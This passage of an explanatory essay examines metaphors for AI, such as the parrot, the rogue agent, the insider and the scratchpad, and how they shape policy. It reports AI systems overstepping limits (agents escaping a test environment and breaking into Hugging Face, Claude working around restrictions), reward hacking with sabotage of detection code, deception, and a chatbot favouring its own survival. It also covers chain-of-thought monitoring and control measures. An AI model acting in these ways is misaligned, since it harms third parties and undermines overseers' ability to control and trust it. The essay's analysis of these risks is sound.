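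The conditions are also getting harder to meet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. A safety case based on reading one model's reasoning doesn't automatically apply to the next, so whoever accepts such a case should ask for new tests with each release. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders the raw text and the relevant details of the design, since a published score alone can't show how much the model computes without writing it down.

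Written reasoning is much less suitable as an explanation for someone affected by a decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan and gives them a chain of thought that never mentions their postcode, the postcode could still have changed the result, just as hints changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. Like an attention map, the text alone can't establish which procedure the bank "actually applied".

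## Word predictor or rogue agent: metaphors in the debate over AI risk

People who disagree about the dangers of AI often picture it differently. Some picture a program that predicts words, which makes warnings of a takeover sound like science fiction. Others picture something more like a creature that can scheme, escape and go rogue. Legislators have heard both descriptions, and each includes claims about what happens inside a model.

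### From parrots to "super intelligence"

The best-known metaphor for the view that language models are only word predictors is "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means involving chance), from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as a system that strings together language from its training data "without any reference to meaning". The paper warned about the energy that large models use, the prejudices they pick up from web text, and readers who mistake fluency for understanding, so it contradicts the argument that a model is harmless because it is only a parrot.

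Writers soon used the phrase without its original argument. By about 2023 it had become "a symbol—like a flag", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, and mostly signalled which side a writer was on. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic, closely reads the original text and calls the analogy increasingly contested. As a description of how models work, the analogy fits a model reciting *Harry Potter* better than one adding 36 to 1959 to date a journal article.

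On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a US Senate subcommittee a similar picture. His written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), describes models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that work like a phone's auto-complete, but on a much larger and more complex scale. He then writes that a model "learns from reading or seeing data about the world". The auto-complete comparison makes models sound too simple to worry about, while "reading" likens them to human pupils, a comparison that later helped Anthropic in court. Altman also told the senators that outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously, a possibility that the auto-complete comparison doesn't suggest.

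Representative Jake Auchincloss, who had given the first AI-written speech in the House, was blunter that year in an interview for Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*: "It can't reason about the world. It is a word prediction algorithm." His claim about reasoning now looks wrong, since AI solves famous open problems in mathematics.

Metaphors that inflate AI are older than ChatGPT. Elon Musk compared AI development to summoning a demon in 2014. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called current AI "a real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine. OpenAI's vocabulary has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 it disclosed more cases of models acting deceptively and warned that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) links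 the warning to an OpenAI page labelled "an alien mind".

A week later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'" (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he’s renaming AI to ‘super intelligence’*). He objected to "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

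| Speaker | Picture | Policy position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Auto-complete on a larger scale | Regulation that encourages safety is essential |
| Auchincloss, 2023 | Word prediction algorithm | People must control AI before it spreads as social media did |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Alien mind | The industry can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
| Trump, September 2026 | Super intelligence | No international control |

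Altman and Auchincloss used a modest metaphor and wanted rules. Trump chose a much grander name and, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, vowed to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. Four statements can't establish a pattern, but they show that a speaker's metaphor is a poor guide to the policy that speaker wants.

### "It only predicts words, so it cannot be dangerous"

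People rarely make this argument in full. It usually comes as a remark like "it's just autocomplete", with the rest left to the listener. The missing parts are roughly these:

1. A language model produces nothing but words.
2. Words do nothing until a person acts on them.
3. A system that predicts words can't work towards a result.
4. The weights are fixed, so the system can't start doing things its developer never saw in tests.

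The first premise is true, give or take the difference between words and tokens.

A model that only outputs words can still do harm, since a forged email is only words. An agent can also act directly, because it is a model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. A command that deletes a folder is a short line of text, and so is a password typed into a login page. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, which only outputs tokens, had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

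The rhyme experiments already contradict the third premise within a single line. Over longer stretches, much of an agent's persistence comes from the software around the model, which runs each command and returns any error message to the model. If training rewarded finished tasks, the most likely continuation after an error is often another attempt by a different method, so the model can keep trying without having planned its later attempts in advance.

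In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Newport cites fixed weights to argue against a speaker who had compared a language model to a baby running little experiments to find out what to say. Newport is right that a deployed model doesn't develop this way. Something like those experiments does happen during reinforcement learning, but it stops when training stops. A system's behavior can still change while its weights stay fixed, because an agent can write files that it and other agents read later. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident left one another messages, so what they did could change from week to week.

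Without the second and third premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. But the word-predictor metaphor does point to a practical question about which systems the model's output is connected to. The same model can do far more damage with a company's passwords than in a chat window.

### The objection that safety laws regulate mathematics

Opponents of AI safety laws sometimes make a legal version of the same argument: a model is only mathematics, and governments shouldn't regulate mathematics. A model's computation is nearly all multiplication and addition, but so is the software in a pacemaker, and regulators inspect pacemakers. Safety laws mostly require companies to test, report and secure certain things before or after they release a product, and don't require anyone to get a licence to multiply matrices.

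The objection comes closest to being right when a law counts operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A critic can reasonably reply that the count is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, but this criticism would apply equally if models ran on something other than mathematics.

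Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he complained that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He did not claim that mathematics should not be regulated.

### The quarrel over "civilizations" and "cheating"

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face systems. A month later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of secret AI "civilizations", with "brave comrades" among the agents. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's reply that agents "do what their code tells them to do", just as water flows down a slope.

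*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that critics of the human-like vocabulary gave three reasons: it overstates the evidence, it shifts blame away from companies, and it prepares the public to grant these systems moral standing they haven't earned. Even people at the same company disagreed. At Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop "self-sacrificing" and "suicide", while Henry Shevlin warned that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are.

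Sinha and the literary scholar Leif Weatherby took the criticism further and argued that the vocabulary damages regulation. Sinha objects to "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" because such terms "misdirect public concern, and derail legal and policy frameworks". Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, doesn't mind people addressing a chatbot as "you", but thinks that a more harmful habit begins in AI research and spreads into headlines and policy recommendations. The claim about research is well supported, but the spread into policy is harder to show. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms are common and becoming more so.

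The word "escape" could misdirect a legislator. It may suggest that a model's weights ended up on a stranger's computer, where nobody can switch the model off. Sinha instead describes agents that got past the barriers of a test environment and used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. A law against stolen or runaway weights might make developers guard them, while a law to prevent what Sinha describes might require developers to isolate their tests better and cancel leaked credentials faster.

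The case against the word "rogue" is mostly about blame. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) compares the agents to a child who worked out a hotel's wifi password, and argues that human-like language hides the flaws people designed into these systems. It recommends *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay from Cybernetic Forests. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, finds that essay's reasoning puzzling. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, Goedecke points out, people could blame OpenAI without proving that interns are mindless. A banking case supports Goedecke's point. Newspapers called Kweku Adoboli, who lost UBS more than $2 billion, a "rogue trader", but the British regulator still fined the bank £29.7 million for its weak controls.

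Goedecke's main argument is that anyone who thought of the agents as broadly human-like would have expected them to divide up work, argue and make sacrifices for the group, whereas someone who thought of them as parrots needs a new theory for each behaviour. Similarly, a chess program such as Stockfish doesn't think, yet "it's trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "it's multiplying floating-point numbers". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had aims in order to predict what it will do.

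The chess example is sound. Stockfish does the same kind of arithmetic whether it attacks or defends, so calling it arithmetic doesn't rule out any behavior. But saying that a system has a goal is a testable claim. If the system finds another route to a result when one is blocked, "goal" is a fair summary. Water passes this test too, as Seth's comparison implies, so the word need not imply a mind. The other half of Seth's remark is more misleading than "goal", because no programmer wrote code telling the agents to attack anyone. Training produced the weights that led them to do so.

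The argument about the agents is weaker, because Goedecke is explaining behaviour after the fact. To compare the two pictures fairly, people would have to write down each picture's predictions before an incident. The human-like picture also leads to some bad predictions, such as that Claude can tell people how it added 36 and 59, or that a model will remember on Tuesday a correction someone gave it on Monday.

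The research that Weatherby attacks provides better evidence for "cheat". Anthropic's researchers had compared their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who is branded as base and decides to live up to it. In experiments published in November 2025, a model learned to use tricks to pass the tests on programming tasks instead of solving the tasks. It then misbehaved in other ways, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect such tricks. When the researchers told the model during training that the tricks were allowed, it kept using them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The word "cheating" suggests that permission should matter, since a trick that the rules allow isn't cheating, whereas describing the tricks as high-scoring outputs gives no reason to expect this.

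Evaluators can also count cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Cawley's title makes a further prediction, that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to trouble on higher-stakes ones, and falling rates on the easy cases don't confirm it.

These differences between words make the Associated Press's advice too broad. In September its stylebook told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs "clearly think and understand". Both treat such words as a single yes-or-no question. A reporter can check whether an agent kept trying to reach a file after it lost access, so "wanted the file" is a tolerable description, but no comparable check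 exists for "felt frustrated".

### "It acts like a schemer, so it has a schemer's motives"

This inference also has hidden premises. Spelled out, the argument is that the agents concealed what they were doing and helped one another, that people who do that have motives such as ambition or loyalty, and that the agents therefore had such motives and will act on them again when they get the chance.

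The description of the behaviour is partly right, but its wording can imply more than the behaviour shows. Axios quotes one agent's log, which contains the phrase "Sacrifice rational". The log shows that the model wrote those words, but given the studies of hints and mazes, a dramatic sentence in a log is weak evidence of a motive, although it is an excellent reason to investigate.

The argument fails when it infers motive from behaviour, because at least two other causes could produce the same behaviour. The training text contains many stories of people who plot, divide up tasks and sacrifice themselves for their friends, and a model trained to continue such text can write similar things. Training may also have rewarded the model for finishing tasks in any way that worked. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by Axios, prefers the second explanation and sees "no evil intent" in it.

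Different causes imply different behaviour later. Someone who schemes out of ambition will probably do so at work, at home and in politics, whereas a model that learned to get around obstacles in programming tests might do it only there. In Anthropic's experiment the misbehaviour did spread beyond the tests, so it isn't safe to assume that it will stay confined to them. But the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the model was told that its original cheating was within the rules. That fits badly with a schemer's motives, because being told the same thing wouldn't remove most of a person's ambition.

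Researchers might try to settle the matter by looking inside the model, but Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) are sceptical of such research. In *Reify This*, they accuse it of treating abstractions and statistical artefacts as concrete things. If a researcher finds a component that is active on stories about betrayal and labels it "scheming", the label alone is indeed no evidence of a scheme. The objection is weaker when researchers change a component and the model's behaviour changes as predicted, as when its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A claim to have found a motive would have to pass at least that test, in several unrelated settings.

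An agent that has gotten around restrictions could do so again even if it has no motives. A regulator can ask how often agents do this, in which settings and with what access, and act on the answers without deciding whether they have motives.

### One worry in two wordings

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry, as Forbes Australia reported it, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Here is a version of it in mental terms:

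> The model wants high scores. It has learned to please the graders instead of helping, and it hides this from anyone who might mark it down. Once it is clever enough, it will take control of the grading.

And here it is without them:

Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including some that score well without helping anyone, such as those that mislead the graders. For a system with more ability and wider access, the highest-scoring outputs may include some that interfere with the grading or with the people who could stop the system.

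The second version doesn't need to assume that the model wants anything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model in training makes 100 attempts at a programming task. Ten solve the problem, 30 pass by recognising the test and returning the expected answer, and 60 fail. The algorithm rewards the 40 that passed. Three quarters of those used the trick, so the trick becomes more probable.

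Saying that a model "wants" high scores is shorter than describing what training makes probable, and most listeners will remember it better. It also implies more. A model that "wants" high scores will presumably keep pursuing them, or something like them, in situations that look nothing like training. The plain description does not settle what a model does after training, when it usually gets no score. Sceptics and worriers need to argue about whether the pursuit would continue, but "wants" makes the answer sound settled. Evidence such as the programming experiment bears directly on this question.

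Saying "the model wants high scores" also obscures the developer's role, because it makes the problem seem to start with the model. The plain wording makes it obvious that somebody chose what to score, and that the developer could choose differently or check for tricks. Neither wording is enough to support a prediction of AI takeover, which also depends on what the model can do, what it has access to and whether anyone would notice in time.

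### What has reached a law, ruling or vote

Most claims that this vocabulary affects policy come from critics who don't name a decision it changed. Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, argues that loaded terms can mislead lawmakers and leave US strategy unbalanced. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, argue that describing AI in human terms lets big technology companies control the narrative about regulation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted to a wide audience that opponents of open-source AI would exploit Patel's essay. Carnegie Endowment (2023) and Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) are more specific.

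| Claimed effect | Grade |
|---|---|
| Legislators have put human-like wording into AI laws | Documented in laws |
| That wording blurs who is responsible | Asserted by critics; one ruling points the other way |
| The picture of a deceptive agent led to a duty to report incidents | The duty is documented in a law; the picture's part in it is an inference |
| Talk of superintelligence steered the UK's 2023 summit towards safety | Visible in debate only |
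| "Regulating mathematics" stopped a safety bill | Visible in debate only; the veto gave another reason |
| "Super intelligence" changes US policy | Visible in debate only; Trump announced a change of wording |
| Human-like stories will help restrict open-source AI | Asserted by critics |

Brookings points to legislation in which AI tools "make" consequential decisions, and worries that this wording hides the people who chose the data and set the thresholds. Colorado's AI law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, defines a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. But it also places duties on the system's developer and deployer, so the wording did not leave responsibility unassigned. Brookings itself notes that many state laws name who must test, disclose and monitor.

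Air Canada has tried to use the gap in responsibility that critics fear. Its chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about fares, and the airline denied liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this a remarkable submission, and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal thus rejected the idea of the chatbot as an independent agent, but the case was a small claim and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

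California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the best evidence that the rogue-agent metaphor has entered safety law. It requires large developers to tell the state when loss of control of a model causes death or injury, and when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Legislators who thought of models as word predictors would have had no reason to include these incidents. But experiments in which models misled their testers may have persuaded them, and the metaphor may have contributed little. The word "deceptive" also creates a legal risk, because a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that deception requires intent and that its model has none.

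Carnegie bases its claim about the UK summit on the event's theme, "safety", a word that people often associate with fears of superintelligence. A speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak a week earlier gives the claim somewhat more support. He mentioned the risk of losing control of a "super intelligence", but called it unlikely and listed it after weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Those other dangers would have justified a summit on safety on their own.

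## Metaphors that help, and for which decisions

Several well-known metaphors for language models began as corrections to worse ones, which treated a chatbot as a mind or as an ordinary computer program. Some of the people who proposed them also wrote down where their comparison fails. Each metaphor helps with some decisions and misleads in others. The same four questions still apply: what people infer from the metaphor, whether the inference is true, whether a decision depends on it, and whether a better description would be just as easy to use.

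### Relying on an answer: the blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, uses a photocopier error to explain why chatbots make things up. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. The machine saved space by storing one image for patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same patch.

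The workers would have suspected an error in a smudged copy, but the copy in Chiang's example was sharp, so they could find the error only by comparing it with the original. Chiang argues that a model has likewise lost most of its training text and fills the gaps with something plausible. That is broadly true, and it matters to anyone deciding whether staff may quote regulations from a chatbot. Staff should look the regulations up first, however fluent the chatbot's answer is.

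The JPEG metaphor fails for exact quotation. Llama 3.1 70B can regenerate nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel, although Chiang wrote that a search for a quote would never find a match, "because the words aren't what's being stored". A model may also keep one book almost intact and hardly anything of another, whereas a JPEG loses detail across the whole picture.

People may also infer that a model can only rephrase its training text. Chiang supported a similar claim with GPT-3's arithmetic. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator. GPT-3 evidently hadn't learned those rules, since its accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers. That evidence is out of date now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

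Chiang also wrote that the analogy would become outdated if models could write text good enough to train new models. Developers now routinely use model-written text in post-training, so by his test the analogy is at least partly outdated. It is still a good warning about unchecked facts.

### A chatbot's statements about itself: role play

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would "probably choose" its own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of such a chatbot as playing a character. The developer's instructions set the scene, the conversation develops it, and the training text provides material to draw on, including plenty of science fiction about machines that fight for their lives.

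Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, using a game of 20 questions as an example. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can give answers that fit the earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Today's reasoning models write text that users don't see, so regenerating their reply may not produce a different object.

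The metaphor usefully implies that a chatbot's first-person statements are weak evidence about what the system will do. A company therefore can't show that its product is honest by quoting the product's claim that it never deceives anyone.

Role play also suggests a way to investigate why a model says something false. If the model is making something up, regenerating the answer several times should produce different inventions. If its weights contain outdated information, it should keep giving the same wrong answer. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup should keep saying that France are the world champions. A model playing a dishonest character should adapt its lies to the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a car-selling chatbot with two customers, one who knows only a car's mileage and one who knows only its age. A dishonest seller would lie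 to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A consumer agency could pose as both customers and compare the answers.

But the paper is about models before reinforcement learning, which nearly every commercial chatbot has had, and it calls the effect of that training on the metaphor "unclear". "It's only playing a part" also sounds harmless, and it suggests an actor who could stop if things got serious. Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking comfort in it, since someone who has lost real money gains nothing from learning that the chatbot was only playing a swindler. The role-play metaphor helps people interpret what a chatbot writes, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to give one access to a bank account.

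### Who gains and who loses: a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. A market price, for example, condenses information about production and demand into one number, and buyers can use it because it leaves so much out. The paper describes someone who gets a chatbot's help with a cover letter as drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants.

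This comparison directs attention to money and power. Writers and publishers need each other, but each would like to pay the other less, and the same conflict now exists between people who produce text and companies that train on it. Earlier technologies of this kind also led to new institutions, mostly because people campaigned for them. Print led to editors and libel law, and financial markets led to deposit insurance and a securities regulator. For a legislator deciding how to share revenue with authors, or whether one company's model should serve every school in the country, this comparison is more useful than an account of attention heads.

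In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi also warn public services that training for good average performance gives up some accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. Suppose a model handles 96% of ordinary benefit claims correctly but only 60% of unusual ones. If unusual claims make up 2% of the total, its overall accuracy is still about 95%, so the benefits office has to test unusual claims separately to notice the problem.

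The comparison with library card catalogues is much weaker for security decisions. Farrell and colleagues write that language models are no more intelligent agents than card catalogues were, and Shalizi (2025) calls them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, which a card catalogue cannot do. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be more like agents, and left those systems for a separate debate. Their comparison with bureaucracies works better, because a bureaucracy can act and can do harm that nobody in it intended.

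### What to ask a developer for: "grown, not built"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, waters it and puts up a trellis, but doesn't decide where each leaf goes. Similarly, a developer picks the design, the data and the training algorithm, but training produces the mechanisms inside the model.

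An inspector used to lifts or bridges would normally ask for the design drawings. The metaphor correctly suggests that a model's design documents won't reveal how it will respond to a forged invoice, so the inspector should ask for test results instead. Amodei also concludes that governments shouldn't yet require companies to scan the inside of their models, because nobody knows what such a law should require. He prefers rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability.

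Calling a model "grown" is misleading in two ways. A model's weights stay fixed once it is in use, whereas a plant keeps growing. Developers also make far more choices than gardeners do, including which answers to reward, so "it just grew that way" is a bad excuse when a chatbot flatters its users.

Some people also use the phrase to support much larger claims. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that minds which are "grown rather than crafted" will probably pursue strange goals, with human extinction as a side effect. Perhaps they will, but that depends on what training rewards and how far the results carry over to new situations. People can often predict how something will grow without fully understanding it, as farmers do with wheat without knowing what every gene does.

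In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott, who has used the metaphor before, now prefers to say plainly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things or how it does them. This wording seems better for a written briefing because it is nearly as short as the metaphor and specifies what engineers don't know.

### Scratch paper and a desk

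In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compares a model's written reasoning to a child writing down an intermediate result, such as 17,468, instead of keeping it in mind. A similar idea appeared in a 2021 paper, which called the technique "Scratchpad" a year before the name "chain of thought" caught on. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating the text as this kind of tool rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

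Scratch paper is a better metaphor for a model's written reasoning than "reading the model's thoughts", because people don't expect scratch paper to be complete. A neighbour's answers copied onto a pupil's scratch paper are good evidence of cheating, but clean paper doesn't prove that the pupil was honest. The metaphor therefore helps a regulator decide whether developers should keep their models' raw reasoning for monitoring.

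The comparison with a child writing out long division fails because the text before a model's answer can help even if it means nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments in which models did better on some reasoning tasks after a string of dots or special "pause" tokens.

People often compare the context window to a desk with papers on it. The model can use the papers on the desk, the desk has limited space, and the next user starts with an empty one. Staff can sensibly conclude from this that they have to supply the current version of a document, and that correcting a figure in one chat won't correct it in anyone else's.

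But closing a chat, unlike clearing a desk, may leave a transcript and a cached file with the company, so the metaphor doesn't help in deciding whether staff may paste in medical records. It also hides a security problem. A clerk can tell an applicant's letter from the boss's orders, but a model processes both as tokens in the same sequence, and a sentence hidden in the letter can sometimes change what the model does. "The model can use only the text in front of it, and any of that text may influence it" covers both points without the metaphor.

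### Treating a model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat a model as they treat any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. His reason is that engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to a particular piece of code but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training texts or weights.

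Nadella slightly overstates the ignorance. Farrell and Shalizi note that someone with the right access to a model and its training data can trace connections from an output back to source texts. But most buyers, such as a bank that rents a model, lack that access, so his point holds for them in practice.

The proposal consists mostly of controls placed outside the model, where the model can't change them. Under it, each organisation decides what a model may access, and every significant action leaves a record that people can read and nobody can alter. No model checks its own work, and an authorised person can stop one in the middle of a task. When something goes wrong, the people affected hear about it. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, explains the principle with a brilliant analyst who still doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability is separate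 from authority.

Suppose a benefits office lets an AI agent read case files and prepare payments. Under the insider rule, the agent has its own login, a human releases each payment, and the log is kept on a system the agent can't reach. If the agent prepares a payment to the wrong person, it may have misread a form, followed an instruction hidden in a letter, or learned in training that closing cases quickly scores well. Whatever the cause, the human can catch the payment before releasing it, and the office doesn't have to decide whether the agent "wanted" anything.

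A comparison that suggests how to treat an AI system can help a regulator more than an explanation of how it works, because designs are often secret and keep changing. A rule based on next-word prediction or a fixed number of layers could be out of date before it takes effect, while a rule about logins and logs would still apply. An inspector can also check compliance by reading the log or asking someone to stop the agent. Nadella does make one demand about mechanism, that models write their reasoning in readable form, but he concedes that this isn't dependable enough on its own.

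The comparison has limits too. Employers deter people by threatening dismissal or prosecution, but such threats may have no effect on a model. A model used in 400 offices can also make the same mistake in all of them at once, whereas a careless clerk affects only one. Nadella partly addresses this by advising that no important outcome depend on a single model. Last year's tests may not apply to this year's model, while an employee vetted last year is still the same person. Calling a model an "insider" could also encourage a company to blame the software as if it were staff, although Nadella insists that the organisation remains responsible. His company sells tools for managing identities and permissions, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

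The insider comparison doesn't work if anyone can download the weights, because there is no employer to enforce the controls. It also doesn't help with some decisions, such as whether a model infringes copyright or whether someone can have their data removed from it. Legislators need to know something about how the model works to make those decisions.

### A right to deletion

Suppose a legislator has to decide whether people should have a right to get their personal data deleted from language models. Two constituents, Anna and Paul, have written in. Anna's old address appears on one forum page. Hundreds of news reports covered Paul's conviction, which an appeal court later overturned. Witnesses at the hearing describe a model as a database, a student and a compressed archive.

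| Metaphor | Rule it suggests | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Find the person's record and delete it by a deadline | The weights contain no separate record to find |
| Student | Don't order anyone to forget; at most, forbid repeating it | A company can copy a model, publish it, or train another without the text |
| Compressed archive | Delete whatever someone can recover | Nobody can cheaply take out one item, and the model may still invent claims about the person |

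Under the database rule, the company could search for Anna's record, find none and truthfully reply that it has nothing to delete. But the rule works well for files the company keeps, including chat transcripts, notes about users and the training collection.

The student metaphor has some basis. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a short guide from a project on generative AI and law, notes that children and models both learn by imitating examples. But the law doesn't order students to forget, partly because of how memory works and partly because such an order would violate their freedom, and a company can't claim that freedom for a file of weights. For Paul, the rule amounts to a filter on the chatbot, which doesn't affect copies that other people run.

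Compression comes closest, because it leads the legislator to ask what can be recovered from the model. Anna's single page probably can't be, while the repeated reports of Paul's conviction may well be. But people expect to be able to delete an item from an archive and save the file again, and the sure way to remove it from a model is to retrain. Incomplete removal could even make things worse for Paul, because a model that lost the reports of his appeal but kept some from the trial would be more likely to describe him as guilty.

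The legislator can do better by taking from each metaphor only the part that is true:

1. The company deletes the person's data from everything it stores as files, including the collection it will use for its next model.
2. It stops its current products from revealing the data, and tests this with rephrased questions.
3. Before publishing any weights, it tests whether they reproduce data that people have asked it to delete, and holds them back if they do.
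4. It corrects or blocks false claims about a person, whether or not the model stores anything about them.

The first duty makes retraining affordable, because a developer with 10,000 valid requests a year can't retrain 10,000 times but can leave all those texts out of a model it was already going to train. Finding the texts will be hard, because people share names and reports misspell them. The filter in the second duty leaves Paul's conviction in the current weights for months. Whether that delay is acceptable is a political choice that policymakers can't settle with any of the metaphors.

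### Memorable metaphors get stretched

A critic could accept all this and still want advisers to stop using metaphors, because people remember the image and forget its limits. The more memorable the image, the more widely it spreads without them. "Grown" began as a remark about what engineers don't understand and was later used in a forecast of extinction. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* quotes Michiel Smit on how picturing AI as a brain leads to the argument that copyright allows training, since a brain can learn and copyright shouldn't restrict learning.

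Some of the stretching is deliberate, as in the legal dispute over image generators, where each side chose a metaphor that made its conclusion look obvious. According to the Institute for Law & AI, artists suing the makers of these generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the artists' works. Others answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

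The objection is right that metaphors can mislead, but plain language can too. "It predicts the next word" accurately describes a model's output, yet people have taken it as proof that a model can't plan. Technical vocabulary is also full of metaphors. GenLaw observes that "training" brings to mind a dog earning treats. And an adviser who avoids metaphors will still be talking to people who already have one in mind, most often that the model is a database.

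Advisers can keep the metaphor out of the rule, as the European Data Protection Board did when it followed the word "absorbed" with a test of whether anyone could extract the data. Similarly, a briefing can use the blurry JPEG metaphor to explain why staff must check quotations, as long as the instruction itself reads "check every quotation against the source".

Advisers can also consider what happens if people take the metaphor too far. Officials who overdo "insider" will probably keep too many logs and delay a useful product, whereas officials who overdo "student" may leave Paul without a remedy. This requires guessing how people will misread a metaphor, which experts do badly because they already know what it is supposed to mean. It would help to try the metaphor on a few colleagues from another department before a hearing and ask what they think follows from it.

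## Explaining a model without false precision

Advisers who distrust metaphors may instead cite details that sound more scientific, such as a parameter count or the name of a component inside the model. These also mislead people when advisers use them to state a number, location or cause more exactly than the evidence supports.

### Numbers, labels and causes

A parameter count is exact, but it doesn't measure ability. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro differs 33-fold depending on whether it includes all the model's weights or only those used for each token, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3 without a larger base model. An official can use the count to estimate how much memory a model needs, but would need results from tests on benefit claims to learn whether the model can sort them.

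A label on an internal component is a researcher's summary of what the component seems to respond to, but people easily mistake it for the concept itself. One contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* writes that Anthropic has identified how "millions of concepts are represented" inside one of its models. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* likewise describes the company's method as uncovering how a model represents ideas such as "friendship" and "Paris".

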